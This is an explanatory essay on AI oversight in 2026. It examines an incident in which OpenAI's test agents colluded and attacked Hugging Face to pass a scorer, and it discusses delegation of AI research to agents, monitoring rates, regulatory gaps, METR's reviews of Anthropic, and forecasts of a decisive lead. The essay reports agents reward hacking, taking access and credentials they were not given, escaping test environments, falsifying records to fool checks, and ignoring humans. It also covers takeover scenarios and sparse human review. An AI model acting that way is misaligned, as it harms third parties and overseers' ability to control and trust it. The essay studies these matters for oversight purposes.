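The other main cause was that many of the tasks in the test, ExploitGym, may have had no solution. In each task, an agent has to use a known flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some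 model had solved.

The agents rarely gave up. OpenAI had allowed some of them far more reasoning than its customers can buy, to measure the most they could do, and the agents that reasoned longest were the most likely to join in. Customers want an agent to persist when a task is hard but solvable. OpenAI now plans to reward models for recognising that a task is broken and stopping, which resembles the remedy that worked for the Gemini models.

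OpenAI had also turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests, since they would have spoiled the measurement, and its system for monitoring agents' written reasoning didn't cover these tests. In later experiments, the agents' tendency to attack computer systems fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and instructions that customers' agents use. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face, though it improved that monitoring after learning what to look for. Both findings are the company's own.

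### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI invited two staff members of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They were a small minority of the tens of thousands OpenAI had started, but the messages let the discoveries of a few spread to hundreds.

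Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task. They then worried that the automated scorer would check how they had obtained it and fail them for cheating. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 mentioned wanting information about the scorer or access to it. Early reports had wrongly suggested that the agents wanted to steal the answers. The version of the scorer that OpenAI used did not check how answers were obtained, so the agents could have submitted theirs at the start and received full marks.

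Many agents recognised that the attack went beyond their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it would have manipulated a real person. Another hesitated until a fellow agent messaged it "GO", which it treated as authorisation. No agent tried to alert a human, and only a handful considered it.

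The agents also learned to falsify parts of the record of their actions, and did so in about 7% of the transcripts. All the falsifications that the investigators found were small, obvious tests. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents often reasoned about how to fool automated checks, but found only rare and weak signs that they tried to deceive people.

The investigation had serious limits. It took six days on OpenAI's premises and mainly covered 7 to 13 July. OpenAI could redact the report, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they marked. They had no access to the model behind about 95% of the activity, and how its behaviour arose in training was outside their remit. Because there was too much material to read, they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. They noticed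 that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. One LessWrong commenter argued that an inquiry on these terms should not be called independent.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, Anthropic has reported incidents similar to OpenAI's, in which agents escaped test environments to cheat on tasks. METR has documented dozens more across all the major AI companies. Most known cases of reward hacking are much less serious than the attack on Hugging Face. The number of reported incidents depends on how hard each company looks for them and how much it publishes.

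### Paperclips or a badly designed test

In some ways the incident resembles a small version of the paperclip story. The agents had an ordinary goal, to pass a test, and pursued it by gathering passwords, access and allies that nobody had offered them. They had the right answers within hours but spent days trying to make sure the answers would count, much like Bostrom's machine, which keeps checking how many paperclips it has made.

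In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) writes that, compared with the reward hacks known six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The figure is her impression of distance, not a probability. She expects that within six months of the report, leading agents will probably be able to keep copies of themselves running secretly inside an AI company. They could then bring newer models into the group and weaken the company's monitoring while the company handed them more and more of its work. These later steps depend on people continuing to delegate without noticing what the agents are doing.

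The more ordinary reading is that OpenAI told software to hack, gave it impossible tasks and turned off the safeguards. OpenAI's technical report calls this an "outlier scenario" that arose from a rare combination of events. A reader of Cotra's essay suggested that the system was just trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating and hiding information had become useful for doing so. This explanation is less frightening than a rebellion, but it is close to what Omohundro meant by a drive.

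The agents' instructions said to use only the specified flaw and warned that other methods would fail, so an agent that took them literally would have stopped. LeCun therefore overstates when he says the agents did exactly what people had asked. They pursued the score at the expense of the instructions. Better tests and the usual safeguards might well have prevented the attack, but would not by themselves have removed that tendency.

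On either reading, the agents' behaviour differs from seeking power over people. An agent seeking such power would try to keep running, hide from its supervisors and keep its access after the test. Some of these agents instead deliberately ended their own runs to gain information for the others. The agent that had coordinated much of the cheating seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face when the company's systems turned out to have no connection with the test.

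Of the 100 agents that joined at the busiest hour, 66 expressed a broader interest in shared infrastructure or passwords, and some stopped working on their own tasks to expand what the group could do. A long-lived agent with a larger task might have found that kind of access worth keeping. The investigators were not asked to determine whether the agents would have done more harm in other circumstances. Cotra thinks the agents could easily have hidden their actions better if they had been trying to fool people instead of a scoring program.

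## Who oversees the most capable systems?

The agents in the July incident were running inside OpenAI, so it was up to OpenAI's staff to stop them, which is the normal arrangement. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, write that at most leading AI companies an outsider can ask, warn or publish "but cannot stop anything". By their standard, control requires identifiable people who can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision behind it and intervene in time to make a difference, and who must answer for it if they fail to.

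Outsiders may not even know which system to ask about. In July 2026, only Anthropic itself used its most capable model, as Stix and colleagues had predicted. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that August, discusses it as "Model 2".

### Handing AI research over to AI

The AI safety organisation Apollo Research uses the word "handoff" for the gradual delegation of AI research to AI agents. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into doing the research, reviewing it and making the decisions. Agents already do most of the work. As of November 2026, Claude was writing more than 90% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, and in August about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering there at any one time. OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour.

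To measure who is in charge of the work, Anthropic uses a six-level scale that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level called "AI collaborates", agents do large parts of a task under close direction. At the next level, "AI leads", they do most of the task from a general request, while people supervise, correct and approve the results. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* rates Claude as leading 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at "AI collaborates" or above, and none of the measured work was fully autonomous.

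The 26% therefore refers to research that still involved people, and Anthropic was rating its own work. These tasks may also make up much less than a quarter of the important work. Globaia, a website that summarises an outside assessment by METR, reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life". But the average may also include lines of research in which AI leads every task. In one recent Anthropic project, agents designed all the experiments, and a person's only meaningful contribution was to set the direction.

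Review has moved to AI as well. At Anthropic, AI monitors check transcripts, the records of what agents have done, and flag about 100,000 of them each week. People read about 50 of those, or one in 2,000. The monitors flag only one or two transcripts in every thousand, so Pistillo and colleagues calculate that there are 50 to 100 million a week in total. People read at most about one in a million of all transcripts. At OpenAI, between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 records of internal coding agents went to a person for review.

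Other AI systems filter and summarise the flagged transcripts before people at Anthropic review 50 of them, so the reviewers should mostly see the ones that look worst. A safety team could learn a great deal from 50 well-chosen cases, but this depends on the filtering, and Anthropic says it did not extensively evaluate the summaries or the human review that follows them. The figures also cover only the company's most-used internal platform. Automated monitoring has gaps too, and some of the newest models are harder to monitor than earlier ones.

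The companies have a strong reason to keep removing people from the process. Anthropic found that Claude's sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input, so the same work would take a fifth of the time without the waiting. The incentive also grows with each approval removed. If a job takes an agent two hours and needs four human approvals of two hours each, it takes ten hours in total, and dropping one approval saves 20% of the time. When only one approval is left, the job takes four hours, and dropping that approval saves half the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

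### What people still decide

People still choose the broad direction of research and make the decisions that would be hard to reverse, such as whether to start an expensive training run or deploy a new model. Pistillo and colleagues name chief executives, chief scientists, the officers in charge of companies' safety policies, and safety committees as the people responsible. They expect companies to start delegating some of these decisions to AI agents too. An agent with that authority could approve another agent for internal use without enough safeguards, or spend the safety budget on experiments that produce nothing useful.

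It is unclear which decisions the companies would refuse to delegate to AI. Anthropic is considering whether to require human approval for some decisions as AI takes on more of its research, but has not said which. Human approval might also be a weak check. In a trial by Anthropic researchers, AI agents advised people on research decisions after secretly being assigned an option to favour, and the people chose that option 86% of the time. If a manager approves nearly all of an agent's proposals, the record of approvals can't show whether the proposals are excellent or the manager has stopped evaluating them.

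Pistillo and colleagues suggest testing managers by slipping deliberately flawed proposals in among the real ones and counting how many they reject. American airports test luggage inspectors in a similar way, by adding images of fake weapons to their X-ray screens. AI companies have let outsiders test their automated monitors this way, but nobody has published such a test of the people behind the monitors.

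People are also slow compared with the systems they supervise. In one case that OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person started looking at it three minutes later, but stopping the agent then took two and a half hours. If a large incident produced 5,000 flags and staff could still read only 50 a week, they would need 100 weeks. Staff would surely work faster in an emergency, as Pistillo and colleagues concede, but probably not thousands of times faster.

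The warning that the handoff will "soon be complete" relies on AI companies' forecasts that agents will be able to develop their successors without people in 2027 or 2028. Companies that are raising money have an incentive to be optimistic about such dates. But oversight is being lost whether or not the forecasts are right, because AI already does most of the reviewing.

### Why internal use escapes the rules

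Product law usually assumes that a company finishes a product and then sells it, and that the sale is the time to check it. But an AI model can do its most consequential work without ever being sold. Kwon and Casper examined the main American and European AI laws and one federal bill as they stood in January 2026, and found that all of them left gaps in their coverage of internal use.

Some gaps come from definitions. The EU's AI Act appears to cover a system a company puts into service for its own use, but exempts one developed and used only for scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper consider that exemption narrow, though a company might argue that it covers a model built purely to do AI research. The laws in California and New York explicitly mention internal use but leave important terms such as "extensively" undefined. The federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation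 Act, would apply its penalties only to systems that a company releases.

An assessment of an internal system may also go out of date quickly, because the company can retrain the system or connect it to new tools whenever it likes. A product for sale has versions, and customers complain if it behaves differently every week. Under the EU rules, the developer decides whether a change is big enough to require a new assessment. California and New York require quarterly reports but don't define which changes a company must report sooner. The share of research led by Claude rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, a period that only two quarterly reports would cover.

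Regulators also have to know what to ask for. The federal bill would give them broad power to demand a company's code, data and model weights. But they would first need a reason to investigate that company, and they wouldn't get one from a system kept inside the company.

### Before, during and after use

The table shows what developers must do under laws already passed. The EU column combines the AI Act with its code of practice, which companies can sign to show how they will comply.

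| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before use | A safety framework, and a report on each new model at release | A safety framework and registration as a developer | A safety framework, and a report to regulators on each model put on the market |
| During use | Quarterly summary of the risks of internal use | Quarterly summary of the risks of internal use | New assessment if the model's abilities change materially |
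| After an incident | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Report serious incidents at any stage of the model's life |

None of these laws requires a company to get permission before using a model internally. Anthropic has its own review process for that step, but it also sets the requirements and decides whether a model passes.

The US government has more influence over releases than its written rules suggest. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework in which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly imposed no licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many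 Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice.

The withdrawal shows that a government can get a powerful model off the market within days, but it is less useful as an example of oversight. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reports that in early November officials were still keeping details of the framework secret, so companies and the public could not judge whether they were applying it fairly. An unexplained power to decide which models people may use will do little to reassure anyone who shares Torges's worry about heads of government. Taking a model away from customers also doesn't in itself stop the company from using it.

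Oversight of systems already in use is mostly voluntary. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The agreement implements the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments from September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors could start work a month before they have standards to audit against. Auditors can examine internal systems as easily as public ones, which is an advantage over rules about release, but the accord does not legally require companies to follow the auditors' recommendations.

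California's quarterly summaries are compulsory, but Kwon and Casper point out that they contain conclusions rather than the test results behind them, and that the law doesn't provide for independent verification. The law protects whistleblowers, so an employee who knows that a summary is false can report it with less fear of dismissal. In September 2026 the state passed another law, SB 813, on independent verification organisations, which may eventually supply some of the missing checks.

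Deadlines for reporting an incident work only if somebody recognises that one has happened. OpenAI disclosed its part in the July attack a day after making the connection, which would meet even New York's 72-hour deadline, but its staff had first seen agents using the internet without permission about eight weeks earlier. After that disclosure, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and found three previously unknown cases, later four, in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

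Companies sometimes disclose more than the law requires. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious behaviour, such as Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Some cases involved the websites of American government agencies. Anthropic notified the agencies and briefed the White House, but didn't name the organisations publicly, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. This is sensible, but it means outsiders mostly have to take the company's word that the effects were minimal.

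Three proposals in Congress would replace much of this with law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place. None had passed as of early December.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. It is the strictest proposal on releases, but approval at that stage would come too late to prevent harm from earlier internal use. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, as in an attack like the one on Hugging Face. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect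 after 18 months, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028, when the companies expect AI to be able to run their research by itself.

Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, and Representative Lori Trahan has since put forward a revised version. The July bill would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to use in grave circumstances, according to Pistillo and colleagues. Transformer reports that the revised version sets no binding federal safety standards. An emergency order can help when a system is already causing harm, but only if officials learn of the emergency and the company is able to carry out the order.

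### METR and Anthropic's risk reports

METR's reviews of Anthropic are the best evidence of how outside oversight works in practice. Anthropic publishes a report on catastrophic risks every three to six months. In the August 2026 edition, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour would probably have been noticed, and that other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if it had gone unnoticed. The report also includes Claude's review of this argument.

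In METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July. They attributed this mainly to the models not being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less to safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

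This is much less reassuring than simple agreement would be. If a model is safe because it is weak, it loses that safety as it improves, and Anthropic is trying to improve it. The review was also limited, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the company's internal version of the report and describe their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the text, but it did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

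METR had found a similar weakness in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risk of AI automating research. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the report, including METR's own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. Anthropic had relied on a small survey of its staff and counted one missing answer as a "no" in its summary.

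A third review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), examined the same risk in the August report, this time with far more access to internal data. The reviewers again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI speeding up AI development. Three days earlier, Anthropic had said in a securities filing that it might soon meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what current models had done.

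METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. Faster progress makes reviews go out of date sooner. The October verdict on misalignment appeared 14 weeks after the date it described. At double speed, that delay would cover as much progress as 28 weeks at the earlier pace.

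METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers go faster. Pistillo and colleagues add that METR had planned to verify how much computing power Anthropic devotes to safety, but this check was dropped partway through the study. The public therefore knows METR's conclusions and roughly what kinds of evidence are missing, but cannot work through the reasoning.

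*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can take back any authority it grants. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Accounting rules would probably disqualify an auditor with such connections.

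Gyges wrote in September, before METR called Anthropic's evidence inadequate a second time. The later reviews count against the idea that METR is too friendly with Anthropic to criticise it. The point about authority is harder to answer, because a bank has to fix its controls when a supervisor finds them inadequate, while Anthropic could disagree with METR's criticism and carry on.

### The companies' case

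Companies have several reasons for wanting to control internal deployment themselves. Their staff understand the systems better than any regulator, and they can change a safeguard in an afternoon, whereas a law may take years. Publishing full details of internal models would help competitors and perhaps hostile governments. Some people in the industry think independent evaluators should question companies the way auditors question them about their accounts, and that good engineering inside the companies will do more for safety than slowing down.

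Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic as wanting to narrow the gap between what AI companies know and what the public knows. The company has promised to admit outside evaluators, who would check the figures it publishes. It also says in *When AI builds itself* that AI able to design its own successor is not inevitable, but could arrive before most institutions are ready. Publishing that warning suggests that the company does not want regulators to relax.

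The need for secrecy is a good reason to withhold some information from the public and from rivals, but it only weakly supports withholding it from inspectors with security clearance. Developers' expertise is also a limited argument against outside inspection. Anthropic's staff know more about Claude than an official does, but METR, with a small team and limited access, twice found serious faults in the staff's reasoning.

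Companies also argue that none of them can slow down alone. A company that stopped to check its systems properly might lose customers and fall behind competitors that carried on. The financial pressure is great. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic entered agreements for up to $517 billion of computing power in the eleven months to August 2026. The argument convincingly explains why companies don't stop, but it supports rules that bind every competitor better than it supports leaving each company to supervise itself.

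Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a first step that would barely slow companies down. Each company would publish the name of a person who can stop a system, say whether anyone has ever tested that power, and report how long it takes to build a system and how long to check it. A company could do this next week without revealing anything about how its models work. If nobody at a company can stop a system, or if checking takes three times as long as building, outsiders would at least find out before an incident.

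## Could one system get far ahead, and would a cap on computing power stop it?

AI companies say they can't slow down alone because rivals would overtake them. This argument is strongest if a company that falls a few months behind might never catch up. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defines the extreme case, a decisive lead, as an advantage big enough for one project to achieve "complete world domination".

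Being first to develop a powerful technology is not enough to take over the world. The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945 and the Soviet Union in August 1949. The United States did not take over the world during the four years when it alone had the bomb. It had few bombs at first and little desire for another war, and bombs are of little use for governing other countries. People who expect AI to give someone a decisive lead think superintelligence would be different because it could do the work of weapons designers, spies, soldiers and administrators all at once.

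Bostrom argued that whether one project gets far ahead depends largely on how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If that takes a few weeks, a rival three months behind will still be working toward human-level AI when the leader has finished. If it takes ten years, several projects will probably make the transition at the same time.

### Routes to a decisive lead

The most discussed way for one system to get far ahead is by speeding up AI research, which would make a lead of a few months worth far more progress. A developer could also pull ahead by running far more copies of a model no better than anyone else's. Peter Wildeford, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), says AI companies use their own systems with something like 10,000 times more compute than outsiders do. That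 is a rough figure from a social-media post, but even a much smaller difference would matter in work that can be split into parallel tasks, such as searching thousands of programs for security flaws. It would matter less in work where one step has to wait for another, such as developing a drug that has to go through trials.

Doing research and running copies of a system both require chips, so a developer could also get ahead by buying most of them. Its rivals might know how to build an equally good system but lack the chips to run it.

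### How fast AI is speeding up AI research

The best public evidence on the research route is METR's finding that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before. A small team spent 11 weeks on the study, interviewing roughly 15 employees and examining data on unreleased models, staffing and training compute. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

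The size of the effect is much less certain. Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Part of the apparent acceleration at Anthropic may have been the company catching up with its competitors. METR adds that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it.

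The unreleased models are strong evidence of a lasting change of pace, but outsiders could easily have missed it. Mowshowitz points out that anyone who looked only at public models could argue that there had been a single jump, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and no lasting change. If a company started to pull away from the rest, its public products might not show it for some time.

Doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than a doubling of researchers' labour, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Suppose that 40% of past progress came from more training compute and 60% from better methods. If compute keeps growing as before, methods have to supply 160% of the old pace to double the total, so they must improve about 2.7 times as fast. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. In Cotra's simple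 model the two matter equally, and multiplying only one of them speeds up the improvement in methods by the square root of that multiple. Labour must therefore increase by a factor of 2.7<sup>2</sup>, or about 7.

Cotra's own range is 4 to 9. She raises her guess for today to about 10, with a lot of uncertainty, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. She compares this to every researcher getting ten days of time for each day that passes outside. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times.

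That agreement is weaker support than it looks, because people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a METR experiment in early 2025, 16 experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. AI agents are far better now, but people may still misjudge how much they help.

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) examines the separate question of whether the acceleration feeds on itself. For that to happen, better AI has to do more research work, and METR's results persuaded Davidson that this effect is much stronger than he had thought. The extra work then has to produce results even if the company gets no more chips for experiments. A doubling of the pace without a shortage of chips holding it back rules out the most pessimistic views, but that limit could appear later. Some new methods may also work only in ever larger training runs,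 which a company with a fixed stock of chips could not make.

Davidson concludes that AI will probably do all AI research sooner than he had expected, but he thinks runaway progress afterwards is only moderately more likely than he did before. He still calls an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable". A company could automate its whole research department and gain a large but not decisive lead.

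### Benchmark tasks and real research

METR also measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

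The trend in METR's time horizons is more trustworthy than any single estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated an earlier METR analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by at most 10%, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

But AI companies can most easily train for tasks with checkable answers. Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, found the acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, and warned that it might not be general. Some of METR's new tests require judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when models had to design new evaluations for METR's researchers, the researchers found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than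 people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Figures from inside the companies are also lower. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help, and fail 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running finished models). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses company data to argue that forecasters have badly overestimated what AI can do in practice. For September, an extrapolation from benchmarks estimated that AI could complete 26.7-hour tasks 80% of the time. That task length is 133 times OpenAI's own central estimate, which works out to about 12 minutes.

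Naam's comparison uses an 80% success standard, which always makes AI look weaker than the 50% standard behind METR's 27 hours. OpenAI's 46% suggests that its agents' horizon at the 50% standard is two or three hours of real research, perhaps a tenth of METR's figure. Part of that difference may come from tasks that nobody could have finished. Even so, Naam has good reason to warn that a benchmark horizon of a day does not mean AI can do a researcher's day of work.

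In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern" able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It expects to have an automated researcher by March 2028. OpenAI does not claim that one system could get far ahead, and it warned that research has many bottlenecks, so overall progress would probably be slower than the growth in code and experiments suggests.

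### Patel's forecast and Erdil's

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he now expects superintelligence sooner than he did. Earlier in the year he would have said it was at least most of a decade away. In November he wrote that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was a couple of years away, and possibly only a couple of months. He expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027.

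Progress in mathematics was a large part of the reason. Patel recalls that in 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. By 2025 they could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in autumn 2026 an OpenAI system solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours. Patel accepts the philosopher Toby Ord's point that AI has shown little ability to ask deep new questions, but replies that it solved a Millennium problem without that ability. He adds that AI research needs the ability even less than mathematics does, because AI companies mostly want to know what makes a model better, while mathematicians want to understand things.

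His main example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Researchers published it in 2017, but most of the ingredients were already known, and an AI researcher he knows thinks people could have invented it two years earlier. A system that could search for a very long time and draw on knowledge of every neighbouring field might find many such combinations of known ideas.

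Checking a proof takes little computing power, but testing a new training method may take thousands of chips for weeks. Some methods also do well in small tests and fail in large ones. AI research can therefore be checked in principle, but doing so uses a lot of computing power, which is the companies' scarcest resource.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, also doubts the forecast. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he says he thinks there isn't enough evidence for a "software-only singularity", in which AI keeps improving itself on a fixed pool of chips and makes about ten years of progress in six months. He puts the chance of this at 10% to 20% over the next three years, and his median date for full automation is 2040. He still expects systems by next year that can beat any game on Steam, a large online games shop.

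Daniel Kokotajlo, who debated Erdil, puts the chance above 50%. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project had already moved their forecasts earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). They take METR's results to mean that AI has made progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. They all now think an AI good enough at research to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

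The original model gave a 4% chance to what then happened, so it was probably wrong somewhere, and Lifland and colleagues say they could not firmly establish where. That is a reason to take the new evidence seriously and not to trust the revised model's exact dates.

Erdil and Kokotajlo agree that the gap between their probabilities is not enormous and that a serious plan is needed either way. But if Kokotajlo is right, a company could gain a decisive lead inside its existing data centres, where few outsiders would notice. If Erdil is right, progress will stay tied to chip supply, and rivals can see a data centre being built years before it opens.

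### How far apart the developers are

Among public AI models, no company's is far ahead so far, and the best from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are nearly equal. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into a single score. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place in October. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, the same as another Anthropic model, which put Google closer to the top than it had been since February.

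Open-weight models are not far behind either. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days they took to match closed models' earlier scores. On 3 December the best of them, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and Amazon Ergo was 177. The delay is longer in hacking. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that the leading open model, GLM-5.3, scored about as well as the best closed models had six or seven months before.

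The same delays would leave the follower further behind if progress sped up. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, a 93-day delay is a factor of 1.8 in task length, so if the leader manages 27-hour tasks, the follower manages tasks of about 15 hours. If the doubling time fell to 1.8 months with the same delay, the factor would be 3.2, which is still far from domination. For a three-month delay to produce a factor of 1,000, task lengths would have to double about every nine days.

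The public gap could be smaller than the real one, because the leading companies keep their best models private. It could also be larger than the gap that would matter in a crisis, because followers can copy a leader by training on its outputs, hiring its staff or stealing its files. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trained a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the recipe for training it and perhaps even the weights. Anyone who stole the weights would catch up in a day if they had the chips to run them.

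### Who has the chips

Very few companies can make those chips. As Aguirre notes, only the Dutch firm ASML builds the machines that etch the most advanced ones. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the vast majority of these chips, and a handful of companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Google design them.

Ownership of large AI computers has also shifted toward companies. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, covers about 500 of these machines. Companies' share of the computing power rose from 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the share of governments and universities shrank. The United States had about 75% of the total and China 15%. The largest machine in March 2025 was Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI built with 200,000 chips for about $7 billion. The dataset covers only a fraction of the world's AI computers, and companies have built much larger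 sites since then.

AI companies often use data centres they don't own. Anthropic trains models in data centres that belong to Amazon. OpenAI uses a site in Abilene, Texas, which another firm built and Oracle operates. The owner of a data centre could in theory cut off a company that tried to seize power, but it would need to notice in time, and it earns a lot of money from the company, which gives it a reason not to investigate. Contracts also last for years, so the company using the chips may have more say over what they do than the owner.

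In an August interview, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (Patel, 2026), the analyst Dylan Patel argues that Anthropic and OpenAI will control most usable computing power within a few years because they earn more from each chip and can outbid everyone else. He and his interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, could not think of a force strong enough to counter this trend. Larger training runs favour larger companies, chips are scarce, and AI-driven research would benefit whoever has the most chips.

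This is a forecast. Google also designs its own chips, so nobody can outbid it for them. But two companies with most of the world's AI chips would be much closer to a decisive lead than you would guess from their test scores. Each could run more copies of its AI than all its smaller rivals combined, and any government that wanted to restrain them would depend on those two suppliers.

### Limits on training and running

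Limiting computing power is the most literal way to keep any single computer from getting too powerful. Aguirre proposes a limit of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP (arithmetic operations) in total for training a system and 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP per second for running it. The training limit is meant to keep systems from becoming too capable, and the running limit is meant to keep them from acting too fast. Copies that work together count as one system under the running limit.

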